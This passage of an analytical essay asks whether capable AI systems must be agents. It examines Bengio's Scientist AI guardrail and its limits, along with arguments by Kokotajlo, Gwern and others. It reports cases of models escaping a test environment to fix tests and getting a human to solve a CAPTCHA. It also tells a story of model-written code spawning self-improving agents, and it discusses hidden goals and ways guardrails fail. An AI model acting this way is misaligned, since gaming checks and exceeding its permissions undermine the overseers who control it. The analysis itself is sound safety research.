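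The argument from divided agency therefore supports the claim that no component need be an agent, but not the claim that agentic power needs no agent. Someone who holds that only self-sustaining systems are agents will deny that the coffee system is one, but not because its work is divided, since they would say the same if a single model did all of it.

Drexler might reject the inference from parts to whole. He points out that no unified agent controls a space programme, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. In an open agency, people can also revise the goal at every round, so attributing one fixed goal to the whole may be misleading. This reply works best where people actually make the choices. If the managers approve whichever plan the critics rate highest, the arrangement pursues the original prompt with very little input from them.

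The goal may also be harder to change than the model suggests. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The whole may also drift towards results that none of its well-meaning members would choose. A manager can change the coffee system's goal by editing one line of text, but in a system that has been building a factory for a year, the old goal also survives in signed contracts, half-finished jobs and earlier plans that the planners receive as background. Changing the prompt would remove none of these, and the next plan might continue the old project even though no part of the system was trying to protect it.

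## The view that a predictor can guide action without being an agent

Dividing an AI system into roles restricts what its planner can do, but the planner may still have its own goals. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a highly intelligent component that has no goals of its own. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a first version with a world model that would generate theories to explain data and an inference machine that would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. They wanted scientists to use the system for research, and developers to use it to check the actions of AI agents and to design more capable AI safely.

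Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, and a mathematical version followed a year later. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. An economist might forecast a bank's failure because the evidence supports it. A speculator might make the same forecast because she has bet against the bank and hopes to frighten its customers. Both need to understand how customers behave, and both may know what effect the forecast would have, but only the speculator lets that effect influence what she says. The paper calls a predictor "disinterested" if, like the economist, it has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

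The paper's main concern is "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in a system's answers. Bengio and colleagues trace it to two ordinary stages of training. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Further training on human ratings then rewards outputs for their effect on the rater, which can teach the model to flatter. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI* that the aim is to limit two of the three conditions for dangerous agency, affordances and goal-directedness, while pursuing the third, intelligence.

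### From raw text to a guarded answer

The design begins by converting raw text into statements that are either true or false, a step called contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. In the paper's example, a flat-earth website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record of this statement is true, although the claim itself is false. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that somebody said it.

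Most text enters the training data as a record that someone claimed something, so a model could learn what people say without learning what is true. To prevent this, training must pair each record that someone claimed *x* with the unobserved statement "*x* is true", whose probability the model has to estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain volcano erupted on Tuesday. A news outlet would report an eruption 90% of the time if it happened and 0.5% of the time if it didn't. One report raises the probability to about 65%, and a second, independent report raises it to 99.7%. If the second outlet copied the first, its report adds almost no evidence, so the records include source and date. Bengio and colleagues expect a model to explain reports by such underlying facts, because one fact can account for many separate reports. They call this an assumption and propose tests for it.

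The second stage trains the Predictor, written *Q*. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" produces the output 0.05. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. Training starts from a prior, *P*₀, which spreads belief over possible causal theories of the world and might favour those with short descriptions. The data, *D*ₙ, then shift belief towards the theories that explain them best:

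*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

The training objective is lowest only when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question. The paper calls such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on what the answers will cause. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if the data are poor. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly at this scale, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

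For difficult questions, another trained model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, these might be the steps of a proof. Only the Predictor estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the system averages over several such attempts.

The third stage is the scaffold, which calls the Predictor and any other tools and determines what leaves the system. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely the same harm is if the system abstains. It then compares the log-odds:

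excess = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

Here *p*₁ is the probability of harm after release and *p*₀ is the probability after abstaining. The rule treats a negative excess as zero. The guardrail checks whether the excess reaches a threshold. If it does, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

In a constructed example, harm is 2% likely if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.1% likely if it does not. The log-odds are −3.89 and −6.91, so the excess is about 3.0. A threshold of 2 blocks this answer, along with any other that multiplies the odds of harm by more than about 7.4. Because the rule responds to relative increases, the scaffold blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% (an excess of 2.3) but allows one that raises it from 40% to 60% (an excess of 0.8), although the second adds far more risk. Designers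 would probably want a lower threshold or a second rule where harm is already likely.

The guardrail also relies on abstaining being safe. That is reasonable in LawZero's example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. It is less reasonable in a hospital, where withholding an answer can lead to a patient's death. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis, and that a guardrail for actions needs a cautious action to fall back on. Small risks can also accumulate. Thirty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds would all pass a threshold of 2, but together they could add 3. Even with a perfect Predictor, either the safety argument must include the assumption that this does not happen, or a developer must check for it in each use.

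### Training that ignores consequences

A Brazil player who wants to predict correctly whether his team will win the World Cup can predict a defeat and then throw the game. LawZero uses this example to explain why rewarding accuracy can be dangerous. If a developer scored a predictor on events that its own forecasts could influence, training would favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive by never letting the effects of a Predictor's deployed outputs influence which Predictor is selected. The rule applies to the training objective, to each update and to the choice between saved versions. It forbids a developer from releasing two versions for a month and keeping whichever turned out more accurate. The developer may include what happened in the data for a later model, but only as an ordinary observation. The rule could be difficult to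 enforce outside the training code. For example, a company that abandoned a design because customers disliked its forecasts would also be selecting predictors by their consequences.

The Predictor still has to forecast consequences, because the guardrail depends on those forecasts. Training penalises it for misjudging how likely an answer is to cause harm, but neither penalises it for giving an answer that would cause harm nor rewards it for preventing harm.

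Bengio and colleagues think that training a Predictor on a fixed set of records removes the source of hidden goals, because reliably reaching an unlikely result requires a search guided by some signal of progress. Reinforcement learning on outcomes provides that signal, since attempts that come closer to the desired result tend to score higher. A fixed set of records contains no information about which Predictors would later bring about a given event, so training on it does not directly select for them.

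The paper also gives a formal version of the rule. It considers swapping possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it would treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same way. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat up and down as mirror images, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries the situation has. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders would find the condition hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule is still an open question.

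In an online discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, readers considered whether training on outcomes creates hidden goals. One participant proposed a spectrum. At the top is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's stock price. If it becomes competent at this, it is almost certainly a powerful agent. Current language models trained with reinforcement learning are many steps lower, because their tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the bottom is a system whose score depends directly on its outputs and not on their effects.

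The spectrum plausibly describes how strongly training pushes a system towards pursuing outcomes, but it doesn't establish that the resulting goals will be hidden. For a goal to be hidden, it must earn the same reward in training as another goal that would lead to different behaviour later. For example, a coding system's goal might be to write working programs or only to pass tests. Outcome training can create this ambiguity but doesn't necessarily do so.

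Removing outcomes from training does not exclude goals either. The same participant accepted that one could train a model to copy the outputs of a powerful agent and so create an agent at the bottom of the spectrum. Another reader pointed out that if a system trained without outcomes needs far more computing power to become equally good at curing cancer, the extra computing power might itself produce more agency. No one in the discussion had a way to calculate the net effect.

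### What the safety theorem bounds

Training involves chance, so even a suitable method might produce a dangerous Predictor. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on how often this can happen. A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that always abstains.

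The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that each band contains Predictors with roughly equal overall error. Two quantities then matter. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

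probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The bound holds because the fraction of dangerous Predictors in every band is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. In a hypothetical example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the overall probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

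The theorem assumes that a finite *C* exists, and it is useful only if *C* × *R* is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They argue that *C* should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points to dangerous Predictors, and that *R* should be small because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

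The paper offers that number only to give a sense of scale, and its assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate the harm in anything that sounds kind, could cause all the errors at once. If one Predictor in a thousand had that flaw, about one in a thousand would be dangerous, however many conversations there were. The paper's appendix notes a similar possibility, that the estimate can collapse when harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Developers could look for dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

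A simpler result does not depend on the claim about *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor will eventually be safe too. This result does not protect against a dangerous version that appears earlier in training.

Both results leave many problems open. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished method. Its safety argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of an honest Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The argument defines danger by the posterior, so a Predictor that overlooked a hazard would still count as safe if the data gave no hint of it. A person must also specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand pressure from a powerful optimiser would arguably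 solve AI alignment by itself, but they think the guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a disinterested forecast can affect events. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the system announces 5%, because its customers stay calm. If the system announces 90%, customers withdraw their money and the chance of failure really is 90%. Both forecasts are correct once published. The condition they satisfy is

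*q* = *Q*(the bank fails | the system announces *q*).

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking an AI for predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes its opportunity to steer events through its predictions, but those predictions may be wrong about the real world, where people read them. One critic in the online discussion also thought the safeguard would fail if AI systems colluded.

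The 2026 version treats each possible announcement as something done to the world from outside. The Predictor can then give a definite answer about what happens if the system announces 5%, and another about what happens if it announces 90%. The scaffold has to pick between consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can pick the one that comes closest. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also leaves the choice to the scaffold. It proposes that the guardrail judge by the highest value in a range of probabilities of harm, so that the system can release an answer, abstain or defer.

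Under this reply, the Predictor doesn't have to prefer one future to another. But a scaffold that announces 5% because the bank will then survive is using a forecast to influence events, just as the speculator did. Unlike her, it has a better purpose and follows a rule that anyone can read.

### Learning human drives

A predictor that learns from human writing might acquire human goals. Contextualisation is supposed to prevent this. If someone wrote "I would do anything to avoid being switched off", the Predictor trains on the fact that the person wrote it and learns to explain why, whereas a language model trains to produce the sentence itself. Bengio and colleagues would not build the Predictor from an existing language model, which might already have acquired such goals, but they think adapting one could provide useful evidence about the method.

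Critics in the online discussion doubted that understanding agents can be kept fully separate from imitating them. A system that predicts agents over long periods has to learn how agents achieve their goals. One critic suggested that this knowledge could lead a model that predicts deceptive agents to see itself as one. The critic also pointed out that several theories can fit the data equally well, and that a very intelligent system might exploit its freedom to choose between them.

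The exact posterior has no such freedom, because it weighs all the theories together, but an approximation might have some. The 2026 paper argues that a hidden goal inside the network would have to either appear in the Explainer's reasoning or cause harms to be consistently underestimated. Training penalises consistent underestimation, and the theorem treats it as rare. Bengio and colleagues admit that some of what a network represents may never be expressed in words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting its knowledge. The defence against a well-hidden goal again depends on the unmeasured quantities *C* and *R*.

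The Predictor could also still imitate. The paper claims that a good Predictor could reproduce the output of an ordinary language model, since one can ask it how likely each possible next word is. A scaffold could use these probabilities to write, word by word, what a ruthless executive would write. Contextualisation stops imitation from being the default, but anyone who controls the scaffold could bring it back.

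### Competition from agents

Another objection is that a useful AI has to run experiments, search for information and adapt to what it finds, so agents will outcompete a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can do all this without changing the Predictor. The scaffold or a person can run the search and give the results to the Predictor as further context. A trained component may even choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewards better predictions and ignores effects on the world.

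The reply works for research questions but is weaker for long practical tasks, because current agents learned much of their skill at these by acting and being rewarded for the results. The paper excludes this kind of training for the Predictor. A Scientist AI would therefore probably need either a very elaborate scaffold or an ordinary agent to work alongside, and with an ordinary agent it would mainly act as a guardrail.

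*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of a predictor as a guardrail. It presents mathematical results on the limits of filters that screen requests to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues had accepted that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. The critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the trusted one is equally capable and probably costs about the same to run. A possible answer is that judging an action is often easier than devising it, and that the agent may have practical skills the Predictor lacks. But the larger that difference in skill, the harder it is to be sure that the Predictor understands what it is approving.

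An agent can also misinterpret a low risk score. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an experiment with a different forecasting tool, in which an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video. Before filing a dispute, the agent consulted the tool, which returned a risk score of zero and advised it to produce a safer next action. The agent took the score as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and filed the dispute as planned. LawZero's design avoids part of this problem because the scaffold enforces the threshold, so the agent does not have to interpret the score. Even so, a low score means only that one specified harm is unlikely, not that the action is correct or authorised.

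The case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical, because there is little direct evidence about the system. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, which tested existing language models and not a trained Predictor. Those models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and they often located the disturbance perfectly. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a magazine article from November, describes the system as one that researchers are still building.

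### Where the agency goes

Bengio and colleagues write that a system whose scaffold calls on an agent may be agentic as a whole even if the Predictor is not. In 2025 they had also described how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, telling it what happened and asking again.

One reader of the 2025 paper argued that a model by itself may not be an agent, while "the model + the way it is used" could be one. Another gave the example of a model that only rates chess moves. If someone plays whichever move it rates highest, the person and the model together play to win. The model is unchanged, but its output now counts as a move. A defender of the proposal answered that an agent picks outputs that will lead to a certain result, so it picks different ones if it expects people to respond differently. A predictor's output,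 the defender said, depends only on what is true, so it stays the same even if people respond differently and the result changes.

Except in the case of self-fulfilling forecasts, that difference is real, and it resembles the one drawn by the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. By that test, the training process might still count as an agent, as the critic did in their actor-critic example, but its goal would be accuracy on fixed records, not any state of the world.

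The coffee shop from the previous section shows how the two positions fit together. Suppose a scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the shelf will be full on Friday under each of three possible orders. The Predictor returns 60%, 85% and 90%, so the scaffold places the third order, and it repeats the query the next day. The Predictor supplies nearly all the intelligence but has no goal involving coffee. The goal is in the scaffold, which contains little more than an instruction to pick the order with the highest probability. Together they are still an agent on the broad definition, like the earlier version of the coffee system.

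Under this proposal, a component can provide most of what makes a system powerful without being an agent, if the Predictor works as intended. The system as a whole still has agency, but it comes from the scaffold. This is useful because people can read and change a goal written in a few lines of code, and a disinterested Predictor would have no reason to resist the change. Much of this benefit disappears if the scaffold gets its proposals from an ordinary AI agent, because the goals are then inside a trained model, where nobody can simply read them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the patch is installed.

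A simple scaffold can be dangerous too, if it searches widely enough. Suppose the Predictor is honest but badly underestimates the harm in one plan out of every 10,000. A person who considers three plans will almost never encounter one of these errors. A scaffold that generates 50,000 plans will encounter about five, and if those plans succeed by harmful means that the Predictor has missed, they may well rank near the top. The theorem relies on dangerous errors being rare because they must be co-ordinated, but here the search can select them without the Predictor co-ordinating them. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

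## The view that powerful systems become agents or produce them

Building an open agency or a Scientist AI requires deliberate effort to keep goals out of the most intelligent component. Several writers doubt that such efforts can last, for three reasons. Training for ability may produce agents even if nobody wants them. Companies that use agents may outcompete those that don't. And a good enough answer to a question may itself be a working agent.

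### Selection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, set out the selection argument in a series of posts in 2021 and 2022. He claims that a developer who keeps selecting systems for power and generality will eventually get an agent. He thinks powerful non-agents are possible, but only if the developer does something clever and costly to avoid agency.

The claim depends on his account of what agents are. *P₂B*, the opening post of the series, defines planning as predicting the consequences of possible actions and taking the ones with good predicted consequences. Plans often go wrong because the planner has an inaccurate picture of the world, too few options or too little time to think. Most good plans therefore include steps that improve later planning. The title is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". One of the post's examples is a person walking through a building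 while looking at her phone, who glances up to find the door handle so that she can better plan how to open the door.

A planner can improve later planning by getting new data or faster methods, by getting better options (such as more money), or by making sure that more planners share its goal. The post uses this idea to explain why aims such as self-preservation and gathering resources help with almost any final goal. A planner that survives, for example, preserves at least one planner with its goal.

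Kokotajlo then describes an agent as a planner that succeeds at this repeatedly, and compares it to a fire, which uses heat and fuel to produce more heat, which reaches more fuel. An agent similarly uses data, money and influence to make plans that bring in more of all three. He also ranks ways of choosing behaviour, roughly by their power and the resources they require. The simplest creatures do what worked for their ancestors, while others learn from their own experience or imitate whoever seems to be succeeding. A planner can do well even where there is nobody to imitate, because it tries out actions in imagination. A developer who selects for success across a wide enough range of situations should therefore end up with planners.

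*P₂B* considers the objection that its argument is trivial, and largely accepts it. It uses "planner" for anything that behaves like one, including a collection of rules of thumb, and "better planning" for nearly any useful preparation. One reader proposed a counterexample, a giant table listing the best action for every situation. The table could not improve its planning, but it would still tend to protect itself and acquire power. Another reader replied that a table that acts like a planner is a planner. This reply defends the theory but makes it very hard to refute. If everything that reliably succeeds in varied situations counts as a planner, then selecting for such success produces planners by definition.

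The more interesting question is how much ability a developer would have to give up, or how much more she would have to spend, to get a capable system that isn't an agent. Kokotajlo called his theory a beta version at best and said that he had nothing like a proof or a decisive study. The answer probably depends on what the selection rewards. AlphaFold came out of intense selection for accurate protein structures and shows no sign of trying to acquire anything. Kokotajlo could reply that AlphaFold is powerful in only one domain. His argument fits a general system much better if it acts in many environments and training rewards it for its results there. Consequence-invariant training is meant to select for general ability without rewarding such results, but nobody yet knows how much ability or money developers would have to give up to use it at scale.

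*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with examples from real systems. It claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. In one example, OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. In another, an OpenAI model came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

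These cases are good evidence that capable models find ways around obstacles, as Kokotajlo's account predicts. They are weaker evidence that training gives a model goals of its own, because both models were working on assigned tasks. Under the broad definition, though, a system that persists in an assigned task is still an agent.

### Competition

The competition argument holds that people will build agents on purpose, so it does not depend on training producing them by accident. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues against Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A "tool AI" calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person to consider. An "agent AI" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy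 such systems.

Part of this pressure is economic. People mostly want results and not advice, so someone who asks for a route would usually prefer to be at the destination without driving. A human who approves each step also slows everything down. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If the human takes a fraction *s* of the total time, then making everything else faster can speed up the whole by a factor of at most

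1/*s*.

Suppose a company has a program that takes ten minutes to draft a decision and a person who takes ten minutes to check it. A program ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11. Even an instantaneous program cuts it only to 10, so the company can at most double its speed while it keeps the checker. As the program gets faster, the company therefore gains a larger speedup from removing the person.

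Gwern's best historical case is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human picked from several moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The human's main remaining job is to prepare openings before the game.

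Chess is a favourable case, because the rules settle who won and a bad move harms nobody. A reader who worked in high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's own examples, agreed that a system limited to advice is too restricted, but said there are many options between advice and full autonomy. Trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, yet their owners tightly limit which actions they can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as something a developer can choose separately from capability. It distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Competition may therefore push companies to give systems some agency without pushing them to reduce the user to an observer.

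### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern makes the more ambitious claim that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Learning and answering involve many choices, Gwern argues, and a system that makes them well will outperform one that passively accepts whatever it is given. Chai and Railton likewise write that agency can give systems capacities that passive ones lack.

A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose a system has to find the melting point of a new material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives results from tests at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 of them before the gap between the highest solid sample and the lowest melted one shrinks to about a degree. If it picks its own tests, it can start at 500, try 750 if the material is still solid, and keep halving the range, so ten tests are enough. If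 *ε* is the tolerable error, the number of random tests grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, while the number of chosen tests grows only in proportion to log(1/*ε*). Gwern cites this kind of result from research on active learning, in which a system asks for the examples that would teach it most. Real problems rarely allow such large savings, but in general a system learns little from most new examples because they resemble ones it already handles well.

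A system can also choose its computations. It can spend longer on the hard parts of a question, or concentrate on the relevant parts of a long text, which is roughly what the "attention" mechanism in modern language models does.

Choosing actions in the world matters most where success is rare. Gwern describes a robot arm learning to grip an object. Gripping takes a long and precise sequence of movements, so a large set of random movements would probably not include a single success, and a passive learner would have nothing to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess, sees how it fails and adjusts the next attempt can improve until it succeeds.

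Gwern also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer questions, as a tool does. It should match the tool wherever acting is useless and beat it wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future for it to benefit from exploring. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, may need far more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data.

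The argument compares what the two kinds of system could do at their best, but a user also cares about what a system will actually do. A speculator can give the same forecast as a disinterested economist but may have a reason not to. An agent that could act as a perfectly good tool might have similar reasons to slant its answers.

Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. If concentrating on part of the input counts as agency, then AlphaFold, which uses attention, is an agent, and hardly any modern system is a tool. The examples about data and robot arms involve agency in a more ordinary sense, but they do not show which component must have it. The rule used to find the melting point in ten tests fits in a few lines of code and needs no intelligence. A scaffold could apply such a rule and pass the results to a model that only makes predictions, as Bengio and colleagues propose. This division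 is harder for the robot arm, because the skill is knowing how to adjust the next attempt.

Google Maps is an awkward example for both sides. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly complain that it makes their areas worse. Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool can therefore shift the traffic of a whole city without controlling any cars. It does this without a long plan, so it falls short of agentic power, but it clearly does not need to be an agent to have such effects.

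### The paperclip script

According to the output argument, a model can be powerful without having goals, but it may still produce an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post from 2022, makes the case with a story. A developer has built a very capable text predictor. It has no wishes, remembers nothing between questions, and does the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thinking in one pass. The developer needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model recommends buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model responds with a short program.

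The program prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model to write code to carry it out, then runs the code. The command for calling the model is a guess, because the model has no information about how the developer runs it. The model's task was to give a helpful reply, and a helpful expert who knew about capable language models might well have suggested something similar, so nothing in the answer reveals a secret wish.

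In the story, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it. The post then imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed an annoying number of orders. In the worst case, one of the model's replies contains a suggestion to keep track of the remaining time, and another contains a rewrite of the original program that can do so. The new programs start more programs across the local computers. One branch begins to store its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest, and shuts the others down. By then a system is improving itself in pursuit of paperclips, although the model inside it has not changed.

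| Step in the story | What the step requires |
|---|---|
| The model recommends buying paperclips online | A good answer |
| The model writes the program | A good answer, including a reasonable guess about what the program would do |
| Somebody runs the program | A decision to act, which the user can supply |
| The program asks for ideas and runs code for each | A loop and a written goal, but no intelligence outside the model |
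| New programs store results and use them to choose what to try next | Feedback, so the whole system is now an agent on the broad definition |
| One branch shuts down the others | An agent made of programs and model calls, though each call may still be only an answer |

The post treats the first version of the program as already an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. That seems too generous, since the program as written runs each idea once and never checks whether any paperclips have arrived. It is closer to a list of instructions than to the robot vacuum cleaner. The agency appears a few steps later, when results begin to affect what the system tries next. Throughout, most of the intelligence comes from the model. The post says that the agent "doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system", and the same is true of the coffee shop's scaffold.

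In the title, the tiger is optimality, which means being extremely good at finding whatever would work. Agents are its teeth because they are usually the most effective way to use a good answer. In a later discussion, the post's author described being an agent as a way to make power effective, not as a source of power. A dog, for example, is an agent, but nobody fears that it will take over the world.

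*Tools want to become agents*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It considers a tool that has to find the best plan its owner can carry out with the resources available. Those resources include energy, money and social influence, but also the AI itself, which may be the most useful. The best plan is therefore likely to use the AI as an agent. One reader objected that anything able to design its own conversion into an agent must already be one. This doesn't follow, because a planner can describe a course of action without any tendency to carry it out, as an architect can design a house and leave the client to decide whether to build it.

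### Replies to the output argument

The most obvious reply is that nobody has to run the program. The post accepts this and counts it in favour of goalless models, because an intelligent agent that wanted the developer to run the code would try to persuade her, whereas the predictor would not. But in 2022 it was natural to imagine a person reading each answer before anything happened. Many scaffolds now run a model's code automatically, so somebody has decided in advance to run the code in every answer. An answer alone still has no effect, but the reply depends on users stopping to decide whether to run the code, and they no longer reliably do.

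The post also argues that refusing the program is not enough. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend using a different model. If she asks only for advice about building a factory, the advice might include a technology that destroys the world when somebody misuses it. If she restricts the advice to improving computers, someone else may use them to build a dangerous AI. These later cases support a somewhat different claim, that very good advice can be dangerous. That is plausible, but the harm now comes from what other people do with the advice. Such advice could have enormous effects without any non-human agent being involved.

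Another reply is that an optimised answer can be harmless. In the discussion after the post, a reader gave the example of measuring a plank to the nearest atom. The equipment might be dangerous, but the answer is just a number. The post's author agreed that the number is safe, because there are so few ways for a number to be surprising. A dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram is harmless for much the same reason, but a baseball optimised for speed would, at a high enough speed, destroy everything around it.

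The same reader then suggested why extreme results tend to be dangerous. Human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow limits. Pushing one quantity to an extreme usually disturbs others, and nothing in the request protects them. This explanation applies to requests that range over the whole physical world, but not to a request for the shortest proof of a theorem, where even the best possible answer is still a proof. The output argument is therefore strong for open-ended requests such as "get as many paperclips as possible", and weak for a model that estimates probabilities or checks contracts. Most of Drexler's services are of the safer kind, provided that nobody asks one to run the whole business.

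A more general complaint applies to all three arguments. Whenever someone proposes an intelligent system that isn't an agent, a critic can answer that it would do its job better as an agent, so some incentive will turn it into one. A participant in another online discussion objected that this makes the problem insoluble by definition, because no proposal could succeed if only the dangerous kind of system can solve any problem and incentives always produce it. The person he was criticising replied that the incentives need not be strong, because people would run a model a great many times, and a lasting agent would need to emerge only once.

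The complaint is fair as a warning. If a route planner, a lookup table and an attention mechanism all count as goal-seeking, the term no longer distinguishes anything. Proponents should therefore say in advance what evidence would count against their arguments, and they can do this without agreeing on the definition of an agent. The selection argument would be much weaker if someone trained a broadly capable predictor on fixed records and experiments found no tendency to steer its users. The output argument would be weaker if powerful models, asked open-ended questions, rarely proposed automated loops even when these would work best.

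### The planning overhang

A model that never develops goals or proposes an agent might still make other agents more powerful. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people once expected AI agents to start out weak and improve gradually. At first, an AI with its own goals would have had about as much influence as an ordinary person who was bad at planning. Instead, companies built language models that were good at planning and forecasting but did not seem to pursue goals. When a goal-seeking system arrives, it can ask those models for plans.

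The post calls this a planning overhang, by analogy with a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates until a new method can suddenly use all of it. The argument is uncomfortable for safety research because a technique that makes language models more reliable could help agents more than people. If the technique raises the models' planning from slightly below human level to human level, people gain little, because they could already plan that well, but an agent that previously planned poorly gains a lot.

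The post considers banning or restricting agents while promoting the goalless models, but expects that somebody would build agents anyway. It instead suggests speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that agents arrive before the overhang grows too large. This is risky because it would bring forward the systems that worry its author.

A weak executor did much better with advice from Anthropic's advisor than without it, which gives the basic mechanism some support. The idea of a sudden jump has held up less well. Developers put the language models themselves into loops and trained them to use tools, rather than waiting for a separate kind of goal-seeking AI to connect to the planners, so agents and planners have improved together.

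If the argument is right, even a Predictor with no stake in any outcome could make a hostile agent more dangerous. Being used by an agent would not make the Predictor an agent. But a developer who has built a safe component would still have to control who can query it.

### How widely companies use agents

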